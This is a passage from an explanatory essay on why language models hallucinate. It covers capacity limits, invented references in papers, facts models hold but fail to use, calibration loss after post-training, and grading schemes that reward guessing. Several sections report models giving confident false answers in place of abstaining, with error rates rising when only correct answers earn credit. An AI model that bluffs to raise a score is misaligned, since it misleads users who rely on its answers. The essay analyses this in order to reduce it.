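A model also has limited capacity. Pretraining's logarithmic penalty is about 8.5 bits for a blind guess among 365 dates and almost zero for a confident correct answer. Storing a birthday that appears 1,000 times in the training text therefore reduces the total penalty by about 8,500 bits, while storing one that appears twice reduces it by about 17. If there isn't room for both, training favours the more frequent one.

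The dropped birthday is not a singleton, so the bound does not include it. A model without enough room to store every fact could end up much like the calibrated model in the earlier example, which stored only Ana's birthday.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured models' storage capacity by training them on made-up biographies and calculating how many bits of information about the people each model had stored. Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about one bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

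When seven eighths of the training text was useless filler, the models stored only about a twentieth as much information from facts they had read 100 times as they did without the filler. The loss was much smaller for facts they had read 1,000 times. On the web, a fact with a hundred mentions is mixed in with an enormous amount of unrelated text, so a model may learn less from a hundred readings there than in an experiment without filler.

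*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. The measurement used random strings, which have no patterns, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 500 tokens per bit of capacity, so the model cannot store most of the detail in that text. A model with a trillion parameters has over a hundred times as much capacity, so limited capacity probably explains fewer of its errors.

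Accuracy on obscure facts rises with model size. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) gave openly available models 500 questions from PopQA, a test of facts about both popular and obscure subjects. Meta's models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters answered 14.2%, 22.6% and 28.0% correctly. If the three models were trained on much the same text, facts missing from that text can't explain why the smallest answered only about half as many questions correctly as the largest. Their training differed in other ways, though, so size alone may not explain the gap.

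### Invented references

References to research articles are a natural test case because Kalai and Vempala accept that their theorem gives no statistical reason for a model to invent them.

Limited capacity, which they suggest as another cause, could well be a problem. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, lists more than 200 million papers. Assuming each title takes 100 bits to store, the titles alone would need 20 billion bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's higher rate, they would fill a model with ten billion parameters.

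Invented references now appear in the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the journal archive PubMed Central. They searched for each title in two large indexes and matched 95.1% of the references. After they removed non-academic sources and corrected badly extracted titles, 1.54% were still unmatched, and they searched for these in Google Scholar.

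Some unmatched titles belong to real works that are missing from the indexes, and others result from formatting errors in the references. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase over the unmatched rate from before language models were widely used. The unmatched rate was stable until late 2022 and then climbed, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

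Language models are very likely the main cause of the rise. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate of invented references was higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44. But the estimate isn't a model's error rate, because it divides by all references, including those that people found themselves. What it measures is:

share of invented references = (share of references that came from models) × (share of those that were invented and that authors left in)

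Nobody knows either factor. If 2% of the references on arXiv came from models, the excess of 0.39% would mean that models invented about 20% of the references they supplied, but if 20% came from models, they invented only about 2%. The same excess therefore fits error rates that differ tenfold, even before we allow for the inventions that authors noticed and deleted.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv moderators also keep out about a fifth of the invented references in submitted manuscripts by rejecting the manuscripts that contain them. Their check covers only titles, so it misses references that combine a real title with invented authors.

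Experiments that ask models directly for references measure how often a model itself invents them. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references. The range is wide because models, subjects and prompts differed. Zhao and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on the rate that readers encounter, since nobody checked the output.

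The measured rate also depends heavily on how fake references are counted. A separate audit in *The Lancet* checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,406 likely fakes according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, or 4,046 according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Both counts imply a rate below one in 20,000, whereas Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is about one in 370.

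The *Lancet* figure averages over papers going back to January 2023, when fakes were much rarer, but this can explain only a small part of the gap. The audit counted individual references judged to be fake, while Zhao and colleagues measured a statistical excess of unmatched titles without deciding which references were invented. That excess can include invented references that no one can prove are fake, but also unmatched titles from any other new source.

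The authors listed on the invented references were 22.2% less likely than those on other references to match any real publication record. When they did match one, the real person had on average 68.8% more publications than the authors listed on comparable genuine references. This would make sense if models attach the names they have read most often to titles that sound right.

This evidence shows that models invent references even though few published titles should appear only once in the training data. It doesn't show that the models failed to recall correct titles they had learned. A writer may ask for a source for a claim that no paper supports. An invented reference could also result from facts that are missing from the training data or appear there too few times, or from a model's limited capacity.

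### Facts a model knows but doesn't use

A clearer test is to ask a model separately for the facts it needed. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with questions about similar scientists. They collected 9,090 profiles based on Wikipedia, removed the names and kept the most similar 0.01% of pairs. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that fit both people, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The tested model had to choose between the two names without searching the web.

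One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a foreign member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choices are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to think only briefly, chose the wrong scientist in 699 of 2,925 questions, or 23.9%. In 60.66% of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. It had answered both incorrectly, which Hu and colleagues count as complete ignorance, in only 1.29%. Across eight combinations of model and thinking setting, that share was highest for the reasoning version of DeepSeek's V3.2, at 5.50%.

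These figures understate how common ignorance was. The two separate questions always have opposite correct answers, so a model that knows nothing about either scientist and replies "no" twice gets one right and doesn't count as completely ignorant.

A better measure is whether the model knew the deciding fact. In the example, that fact is that Einstein received the prize, and anyone who knows it can rule him out without knowing anything about Witten. Hu and colleagues publish enough detail to calculate how often a model got the deciding fact wrong.

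| Model and setting | Error rate | Errors with both facts right | Errors with the deciding fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 61% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 36% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 55% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 45% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 58% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 53% | 22% |
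| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 78% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 80% | 17% |

In the remaining errors, the model had the deciding fact right but wrongly attributed it to the other scientist as well, which left it with no candidate who fitted the description.

So a model lacked the deciding fact in about 15% to 31% of errors, far above the figures for complete ignorance. Even this range may be too low, because a model that tends to say "yes" can get the deciding fact right by luck. If we count every error in which the model got either fact wrong, the range is 20% to 64%. In six of the eight settings, most errors still came from models that had answered both questions correctly.

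More thinking mostly helped with facts the model already knew. With high thinking, Claude's errors where it had both facts right fell from 424 to 66, a drop of 84%. Its other errors fell from 275 to 116, a drop of 58%. Claude had the same training text in both settings, and hence the same singleton rate, but its error rate differed almost fourfold. However, GPT-5.2 improved only slightly, and Gemini did slightly worse.

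Hu and colleagues also put both scientists' profiles in the prompt. Six of the eight settings then produced no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. Models can therefore compare two profiles when the prompt contains the facts. This control doesn't show whether a model failed to recall the facts or never learned them, though, because the profiles would supply them in either case.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcuts. A model may answer Einstein when a description relates to special relativity, even if the description says that the person did not formulate that theory, because the training text so often links Einstein to it. They didn't measure how often the training text makes such links. Fame alone doesn't explain the errors, since every model made fewer of them when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They measured fame by combining the length of a scientist's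 Wikipedia page, its views and its external links.

Error rates were lower when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1%. GPT-5.2's error rate with high thinking fell from 10.9% to 5.1%, and DeepSeek's without reasoning fell from 38.4% to 27.8%. Training text probably mentions famous scientists more often, so this result fits the idea that repeated exposure to a fact makes it easier to use as well as to learn.

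These percentages don't apply to ordinary questions, because every scientist in the test has a Wikipedia page, the pairs were unusually easy to confuse, and the models had to choose one of two names. On a test about strangers' birthdays, almost every error would come from missing knowledge. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how common such failures are in real use and that their test leaves out open-ended invention and failures to abstain. They also built similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, and GPT-5.2 got 11.4% of them wrong.

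An unrelated medical study, *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), found something similar. Physicians checked models' answers about published case reports, in tasks such as putting events in order and interpreting laboratory results. They attributed 64% to 72% of the errors that remained to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge.

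In such tasks the prompt contains the case, so missing facts were unlikely to be the main problem. The study also counts any misleading medical content as a hallucination, which is a broader definition than a plausible falsehood. A physician who reads a finished answer can't tell whether the model would have recalled the relevant fact if asked for it directly.

### Does a recoverable answer count as knowledge?

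Another way to look for unused knowledge is to reword the question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They wrote up to 30 rewordings of each question and also varied the instructions and the randomness in the model's choice of words. If any version produced the correct answer, they classed the knowledge as accessible.

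By this standard, with ten rewordings, the knowledge was accessible in 62% of errors. In another 36%, the model gave neither a correct answer nor any sign of uncertainty in any version. In the remaining 2%, it never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the accessible share rose only to 64%, but the share with neither a correct answer nor any sign of uncertainty fell from 36% to 4%.

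The obvious objection is that a model could get some rewordings right by luck. If a model knew none of the answers but had a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each independent try, it would be right at least once on 40% of questions with ten rewordings and on 79% with 30. Luck matters little for birthdays, where each guess has a one in 365 chance of being right, but it matters more for trivia questions with only a few plausible names.

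Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings contained no hints and didn't make the right answer more probable. This rules out help from the wording, but some corrections could still be luck. Luck probably doesn't explain all of them, because the labels settled after about ten rewordings. If every error had the same small chance of being corrected, further rewordings would have kept correcting more.

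Yet the knowledge they found was often weak. For the typical error that some rewording corrected, Gemma was right on about five of the 30 rewordings and Llama on about four. A blind guess at a birthday would not be right that often, but a guess based on someone's name or nationality could be. Kim and colleagues also assembled their questions by category, so the share among a model's errors in general may not be 62%.

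They then ran existing methods for reducing hallucination, using only the original wording. Methods based on the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the errors they detected when the knowledge was accessible, but only 3.9% when no version had produced the right answer. This difference doesn't prove that the model had stored the answers, because questions on which a model guesses well would also be easier to correct.

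Ruscio and Thompson looked for the missing answers inside the models. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and the last layer's output determines the score of each possible next token. They tested whether, at intermediate layers, the first token of the correct answer scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. If the question asks where someone was born, for example, the other answers are also places, so a token wouldn't pass merely by fitting the type of question.

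They used three methods to read the layers. The table gives the share of failures in which the correct token was readable, across eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A failure here means the model preferred another word or number to the correct first token.

| Method | Failures with a readable answer |
|---|---|
| The model's own output step, applied to earlier layers | 23.2% to 41.8% |
| The same step, adjusted for each layer | 33.3% to 42.5% |
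| A classifier trained to pick out correct answers | 27.2% to 30.8% |
| The same classifier, trained on random labels | 10.0% to 14.9% |
| All of the first three methods | 9.8% to 16.0% |

The classifier trained on random labels did about as well as picking one of the nine candidates at random, which would succeed about 11% of the time. The properly trained classifier did 14 to 21 percentage points better.

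The three methods often disagreed about individual questions, but they agreed more than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B, all three flagged the same 13.4% of failures, whereas independent methods with the same success rates would all have flagged about 5%.

These controls don't rule out educated guesses. If a surname suggests a country, the right country may be readable even if the training text never mentions the person. Ruscio and Thompson therefore avoid calling a readable answer knowledge or belief.

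Stronger evidence of stored facts comes from a smaller set of questions, between 18 and 45 for each model, that the model answered correctly with one prompt layout but not with another. Copying internal activity from the successful attempt into the failed one produced the correct first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases, compared with 0% to 12.0% when the activity came from a successful answer to a different question. The copied activity was therefore specific to the fact, not a general signal that improves answers.

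Ruscio and Thompson also changed the final layer so that it supported the correct first token as strongly as it did when the model answered correctly. The correct token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of all failures. But among failures in which the model had been equally far from choosing the correct token, the change worked less often if the answer had been readable.

Even with the first token supplied, the models completed the full answer correctly in only 30.5% to 38.0% of the failures. A model that had stored the whole answer should often be able to finish it from there, so many of these small models' failures probably involve facts they never fully learned. Ruscio and Thompson caution that other ways of supplying the first token might work better.

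## How much do later training and grading change the rate?

A model that lacks a fact, or can't recall it, can still avoid a falsehood by saying "I don't know". How often it does so depends largely on post-training, which the lower bounds don't cover. The bounds apply to an assistant only after we subtract its miscalibration from them, and post-training often makes that miscalibration large.

### Why prediction makes a base model calibrated

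Pretraining's logarithmic penalty pushes a base model towards calibration, and Kalai and colleagues use a simple adjustment to show how. They take every reply to which the model gives a probability above the bound's threshold, multiply those probabilities by the same number s, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one.

Suppose the model gives these replies 80% of its probability, but they make up only 70% of what the source produces. Using natural logarithms, the adjustment changes the average penalty by:

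change in penalty = ln(0.8s + 0.2) − 0.7 ln s

When s is 1, nothing changes, and the slope of the curve there is 0.8 − 0.7, or 0.1, which is exactly the model's miscalibration. If the slope isn't zero, some other value of s gives a lower penalty. Here the best value is about 0.58, which lowers the replies' share of the model's probability to 70%. So a miscalibrated model could improve its score by changing a single number, and training should make such an easy improvement.

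The training incentive to reduce miscalibration weakens quickly as miscalibration shrinks. In this example, correcting a miscalibration of 0.10 saves about 0.04 bits per reply, but correcting one of 0.02 saves only about 0.001 bits. The bound subtracts miscalibration in full, so a miscalibration of 0.02 that hardly matters in training can still lower the bound by two percentage points.

The model must also be able to learn the adjustment. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that this is difficult because a model writes one token at a time. To become less confident in "Paris", it has to change its first few tokens, so it needs a rough estimate of how likely it is to answer Paris before it has written anything. A model can plausibly make that estimate for a question about a capital city, but much less plausibly for a long maths problem,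 where it finds the answer only by working through the steps.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. They only partly prove that pretraining finds the easily learned adjustments, so that step depends on experiments.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known early evidence comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report that cover multiple-choice questions with options A to D. GPT-4's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and these questions are a special case because the whole answer is a single letter.

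Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on questions whose answers can be worded in many ways. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. If 35 of the 50 replies meant Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. If a model is calibrated, its most common answer is right on about 70% of the questions where it has that level of confidence.

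These tests, more than 650 in all, covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and used questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two collections of maths problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones were calibrated about as well as the large ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

The training method seems to matter. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable. Unlike training to predict text, this method doesn't reward the model for assigning answers probabilities that match how often they are right.

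Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on the maths problems, even in base models. On grade-school problems, the base models' most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts did not reach it, so the models were underconfident. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

These tests support the assumption that base models have low miscalibration, and they give good reason not to assume the same of assistants. They don't give a value for the miscalibration term in the bound, because they measure confidence in one answer to each test question, while the bound compares total probabilities across the training distribution.

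High miscalibration removes the guarantee that a model will hallucinate, but it doesn't by itself reduce hallucination. Suppose 20% of birthday questions have answers missing from the training data, the source always gives a date, and a model recalls all the other birthdays perfectly. The table shows three ways the model could handle the questions with missing answers, ignoring the bound's smaller corrections.

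| Reply when the birthday is missing | Miscalibration | Floor | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date picked at random | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| One date, with complete confidence | 0.2 | 0% | 20% |
| "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

The overconfident model and the one that abstains have the same miscalibration and the same lower bound on hallucination, but only the overconfident one hallucinates. So the finding that post-training damages calibration doesn't show whether it increases or reduces falsehoods. That depends on whether post-training shifts the model's probability to "I don't know" or to a single guess.

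### Sampling and greedy decoding

Kalai and colleagues define the error rate as the chance that a reply sampled from the model is false. Real systems don't always sample this way. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of 1, the software picks tokens with exactly the probabilities the model gives them. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

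We can apply the theorem to greedy output by treating it as the output of a different model. This model puts all its probability on one reply to each question, so its miscalibration can be large and its lower bound can be zero, even if the original model was perfectly calibrated.

Greedy decoding's effect on the actual error rate depends on why the model was unsure. If the model has no information about a birthday, greedy decoding replaces a random date with a fixed one that is wrong just as often. If it has partly learned the birthday and assigns the right date a 60% probability, sampling produces a wrong date 40% of the time, while greedy decoding always produces the right one. Greedy decoding thus reduces errors on weakly learned facts, but those errors were not part of the lower bound.

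Abstention makes the difference larger. In an earlier example, the source answered nine out of ten birthday questions and abstained on the tenth. For a missing birthday, a calibrated model that imitates this source gives 10% of its probability to "I don't know" and about 0.25% to each of the 365 dates, so "I don't know" is the most likely reply. If the software always chose the most likely whole reply, this model would abstain on every missing birthday and still answer correctly whenever it had stored the date. Its error rate on missing birthdays would fall from nearly 90% to zero, with no further training.

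Software normally picks one token at a time, however, rather than comparing whole replies. If most replies in the training text begin with "Her birthday is", greedy decoding will write those words and then have to continue with a date. The model would then hallucinate about every missing birthday instead of nine in ten. So with greedy decoding, the same calibrated model could hallucinate more or less than the bound for sampling suggests, depending on how people phrased the answers in its training text.

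### The same facts with a threefold difference in errors

OpenAI's models show how much the tendency to abstain matters. Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to compare o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, with gpt-5-thinking-mini, released a few months later. The figures are shares of all questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

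The newer model gave almost as many correct answers as o4-mini and about a third as many wrong ones, so its abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers. If it had instead declined a random half of the questions that o4-mini answered, its share of correct answers would have been about half of o4-mini's, or 12%.

The two models may have been trained on different text, which weakens this comparison. A later test by Kalai and colleagues avoids this problem by changing only the instructions. They asked GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions in the usual way, then again with a note saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should guess if unsure.

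| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told that only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Adding one instruction nearly quadrupled GPT-5-mini's error rate. The model, its training text and the questions stayed the same, so the share of missing facts did too. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, which suggests that GPT-5-mini usually declines questions it is unlikely to get right. The same instruction raised o4-mini's error rate only from 76.8% to 79.3%, because o4-mini was already guessing on nearly every question.

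Missing and half-learned facts limit how many questions a model can answer correctly, but they don't determine how many of the rest it answers falsely. GPT-5-mini could give false answers to anywhere from about a fifth to more than three quarters of all questions, depending on one sentence in the prompt.

### Current models on AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes results for newer models on its AA-Omniscience test. Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports rates of 55% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at their highest effort setting.

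As in the original test, this rate is a share only of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so to get the error rate per question we have to multiply by the share of those questions:

wrong answers per question = "hallucination rate" × (1 − share answered correctly)

Artificial Analysis doesn't list every figure for every model, but it publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly.

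| Model and setting | Correct | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 68% | About 69% | 22% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | Not stated | 59% | At most 19%, if at least 68% were correct |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high reasoning | About 59% | 11% | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high reasoning | Not stated | 4% | At most 4% |

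Claude Fable 5.1's rate works out higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, so 59% is not the top of the range. The assumption about Astra's accuracy is reasonable, because Artificial Analysis ranks it second only to the newer Claude Fable 5.2 for correct answers. Despite the 59% rate, a user who asks Astra questions like these would get a wrong answer less than a fifth of the time.

Differences in missing mass do not explain the gap in error rates between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude failed to give a correct answer to 32% of the questions and Gemini to about 41%. If errors followed from missing facts, Gemini would make more of them, but it made only about a fifth as many. Some of Claude's correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so the gap in knowledge may be smaller than nine points, but that would still not explain Gemini's much lower error rate.

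The "hallucination rate" is also, by design, a poor measure of how many facts a model is missing, since it is close to 100% for any model that always guesses and zero for one that always abstains. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in early September, the lowest rate on the previous version of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only a billion parameters. A model that small can't have learned most of these facts, so it must have declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer.

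Missing facts might still affect the rate indirectly. Kalai and colleagues argue that a small model may more easily identify what it can't answer. A model with no Māori can respond "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with a little has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. By the same reasoning, a model trained on one or two mentions of a subject may be more likely to guess about it than a model trained on none.

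Rates also change quickly from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the previous version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. If two models answer about the same share of questions correctly, the one with the much lower rate must be giving abstentions or partial answers in place of wrong answers. Progress isn't steady. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest rates, but a year later Claude Fable 5.1 had one of the higher ones.

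### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that many models still guess, even though they can learn to abstain, because of the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This provably favours guessing, because one of the possible answers must be correct, so at least one has some chance of being right, however small. Giving that answer earns more on average than abstaining, which always earns zero.

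Guessing an unknown birthday slightly raises a model's expected score. A model that guesses 1,000 strangers' birthdays gets about three points and states about 997 falsehoods, but it still ranks above a model that always abstains and gets no points.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is p − L(1 − p). This is above zero only if:

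p > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. With a penalty of three points the threshold is 75%, and with nine it is 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty in each question, because how cautious a model should be depends on the situation. For example, a wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry.

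The proof concerns the best strategy on a test. It helps explain the behavior of real models only if developers train or select models for high scores on such tests. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests used by four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, could still score an abstention lower than a reply with factual errors, at 3 or 4 points out of 10 compared with 5 or 6.

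This shows that right-or-wrong grading is common, but several of the ten tests have little to do with recalling facts. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether a model can fix software bugs, and it isn't obvious that rewarding a model for attempting a repair teaches it to make up birthdays. Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations create incentives to guess but don't directly cause hallucinations.

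### Testing the grading argument

In an experiment on these incentives in the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025 and added a simple safeguard. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system replied "I don't know". The published scores imply the following shares of correct and wrong answers.

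| Model | Correct, without safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some correct ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When each wrong answer was penalized one point, the safeguard improved all four models' scores.

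Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. The safeguard now improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. But they had to change the safeguard for the zero-penalty case. Abstaining can't raise a score when there is no penalty for wrong answers, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. The experiment therefore shows that a developer could keep a consistency check both with and without a penalty if the model is told which case applies. It doesn't show that stating the rules makes abstention compatible with the highest accuracy on the same question.

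In all cases but one, stating the rules led the models to abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but they still didn't abstain enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. Stating the rules is not enough if a model misjudges how likely it is to be right.

None of this tests the central causal claim, that right-or-wrong grading made the models guess. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model with different penalties for wrong answers and compare how often they hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models. Their experiment shows which changes a developer would be encouraged to adopt under a given scoring rule.

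The rise in errors between two earlier OpenAI models, o1 and its successor o3, fits the argument. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports results on PersonQA, a test about public figures. o1 had an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 16%, while o3 had 59% and 33%. If these are all shares of the same questions, o3 left only about 8% without a definite answer, compared with 37% for o1. It gave more right answers and also about twice as many false ones, as we would expect from training that rewards attempts. But the two models differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that grading was responsible.

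Other evidence suggests grading is only one of several causes. The Mistral model that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be overconfident was trained on preferences between replies, not on right-or-wrong marks. People may prefer confident answers, or this training may make a model more certain of the answers it already favours. Either could produce overconfidence even if every leaderboard penalised errors.

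Developers have also reduced hallucination while most tests still used plain accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini hallucinates less than o4-mini but is two points less accurate on SimpleQA, a tradeoff OpenAI accepted. So the incentive to guess exists, but it doesn't always prevail, at least when a developer cares about errors for other reasons.

Some rankings now penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its overall index of model ability, and its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's high position to fewer hallucinations. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the index a month later, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists the best AA-Omniscience score among its strengths. Google may have reduced hallucinations for its own reasons, but doing so would not have improved its models' positions in a ranking based on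 accuracy alone. Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by about nine points on accuracy, but Gemini leads by eight when a point is deducted for each wrong answer.

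## Which errors come from false data, weak models or misread sources?

Better grading can discourage a model from guessing, but some falsehoods aren't guesses about missing facts. A model may also repeat a common misconception, miscount the letters in a word or contradict a document the user has just given it. The singleton bound doesn't cover these errors, but Kalai and colleagues derive it from a more general bound, which they apply to almost every kind of error.

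### Turning a language model into a classifier

The wider bound compares writing with what looks like an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Valid statements are the true ones and "I don't know". In the version without prompts, the bound is:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration

The misclassification rate is the share of statements classified wrongly on a particular test. Half of the test consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which the training source produces them, and the other half consists of plausible false statements, all equally likely to come up. A statement is classified as valid if the language model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of plausible false statements. Miscalibration is again the difference between the total probability the model gives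 to the statements above this threshold and the total the source gives to those same statements.

Suppose a source produces ten valid statements, each 10% of the time, and one of them is "I don't know". There are also 1,000 plausible false statements, so the threshold is 0.1% and the ratio term is 1%. The table shows the bound for four invented models.

| What the model does | Misclassification rate | Miscalibration | Floor | Actual error rate |
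|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows eight valid statements and spreads the other 20% of its probability evenly over everything else | 10% | 0 | 19% | 20% |
| Knows the same eight but puts the other 20% on 100 false statements | 15% | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| Always outputs "I don't know" | 45% | 90% | None | 0% |
| Gives each valid statement 8% and a single false one 20% | 0.05% | 0 | None | 20% |

The model in the first row misjudges the two valid statements it doesn't know. These make up 20% of the source's output but only 10% of the test, because valid statements make up half the test. Doubling the misclassification rate corrects for this. The model in the third row also misjudges most valid statements, but its miscalibration cancels the lower bound. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) use a similar case in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* to show that the bound is consistent with models that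 never hallucinate.

The proof extends the earlier threshold argument from birthdays to statements of any kind. As before, both kinds of misclassification, false statements above the threshold and valid ones below it, imply that the model generates false output.

The singleton bound follows because no model can beat chance on facts missing from its training data, so it misjudges half of the test items about them. If 20% of questions are about such facts, the misclassification rate is at least about 10%, and doubling that rate gives a bound of 20%.

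### Models that can't tell the answers apart

A model can also fail the validity test even when its training data contain everything it needs. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, the standard language models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predict each word from only the previous two. Their example has two sentence openings, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and two possible endings, "her mind" and "his mind".

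After either opening, a trigram model's prediction depends only on "out of", so it must assign the same probabilities in both cases. If it gives "her mind" a probability of 70%, it is wrong 30% of the time after "She" and 70% after "He". If the two openings are equally common, its average error rate is 50%, and any other probability would give the same average.

The bound for multiple-choice questions gives the same figure. No trigram model can judge these endings better than chance, so the lowest possible misclassification rate is 50%, and with two options the bound is 2 × (1 − 1/2) × 50%, or 50%. More training text would not help, even though the singleton rate for such common phrases would be close to zero. A model that uses more of the preceding words could solve the problem, but the amount of data this type of model needs grows exponentially with the number of words it uses.

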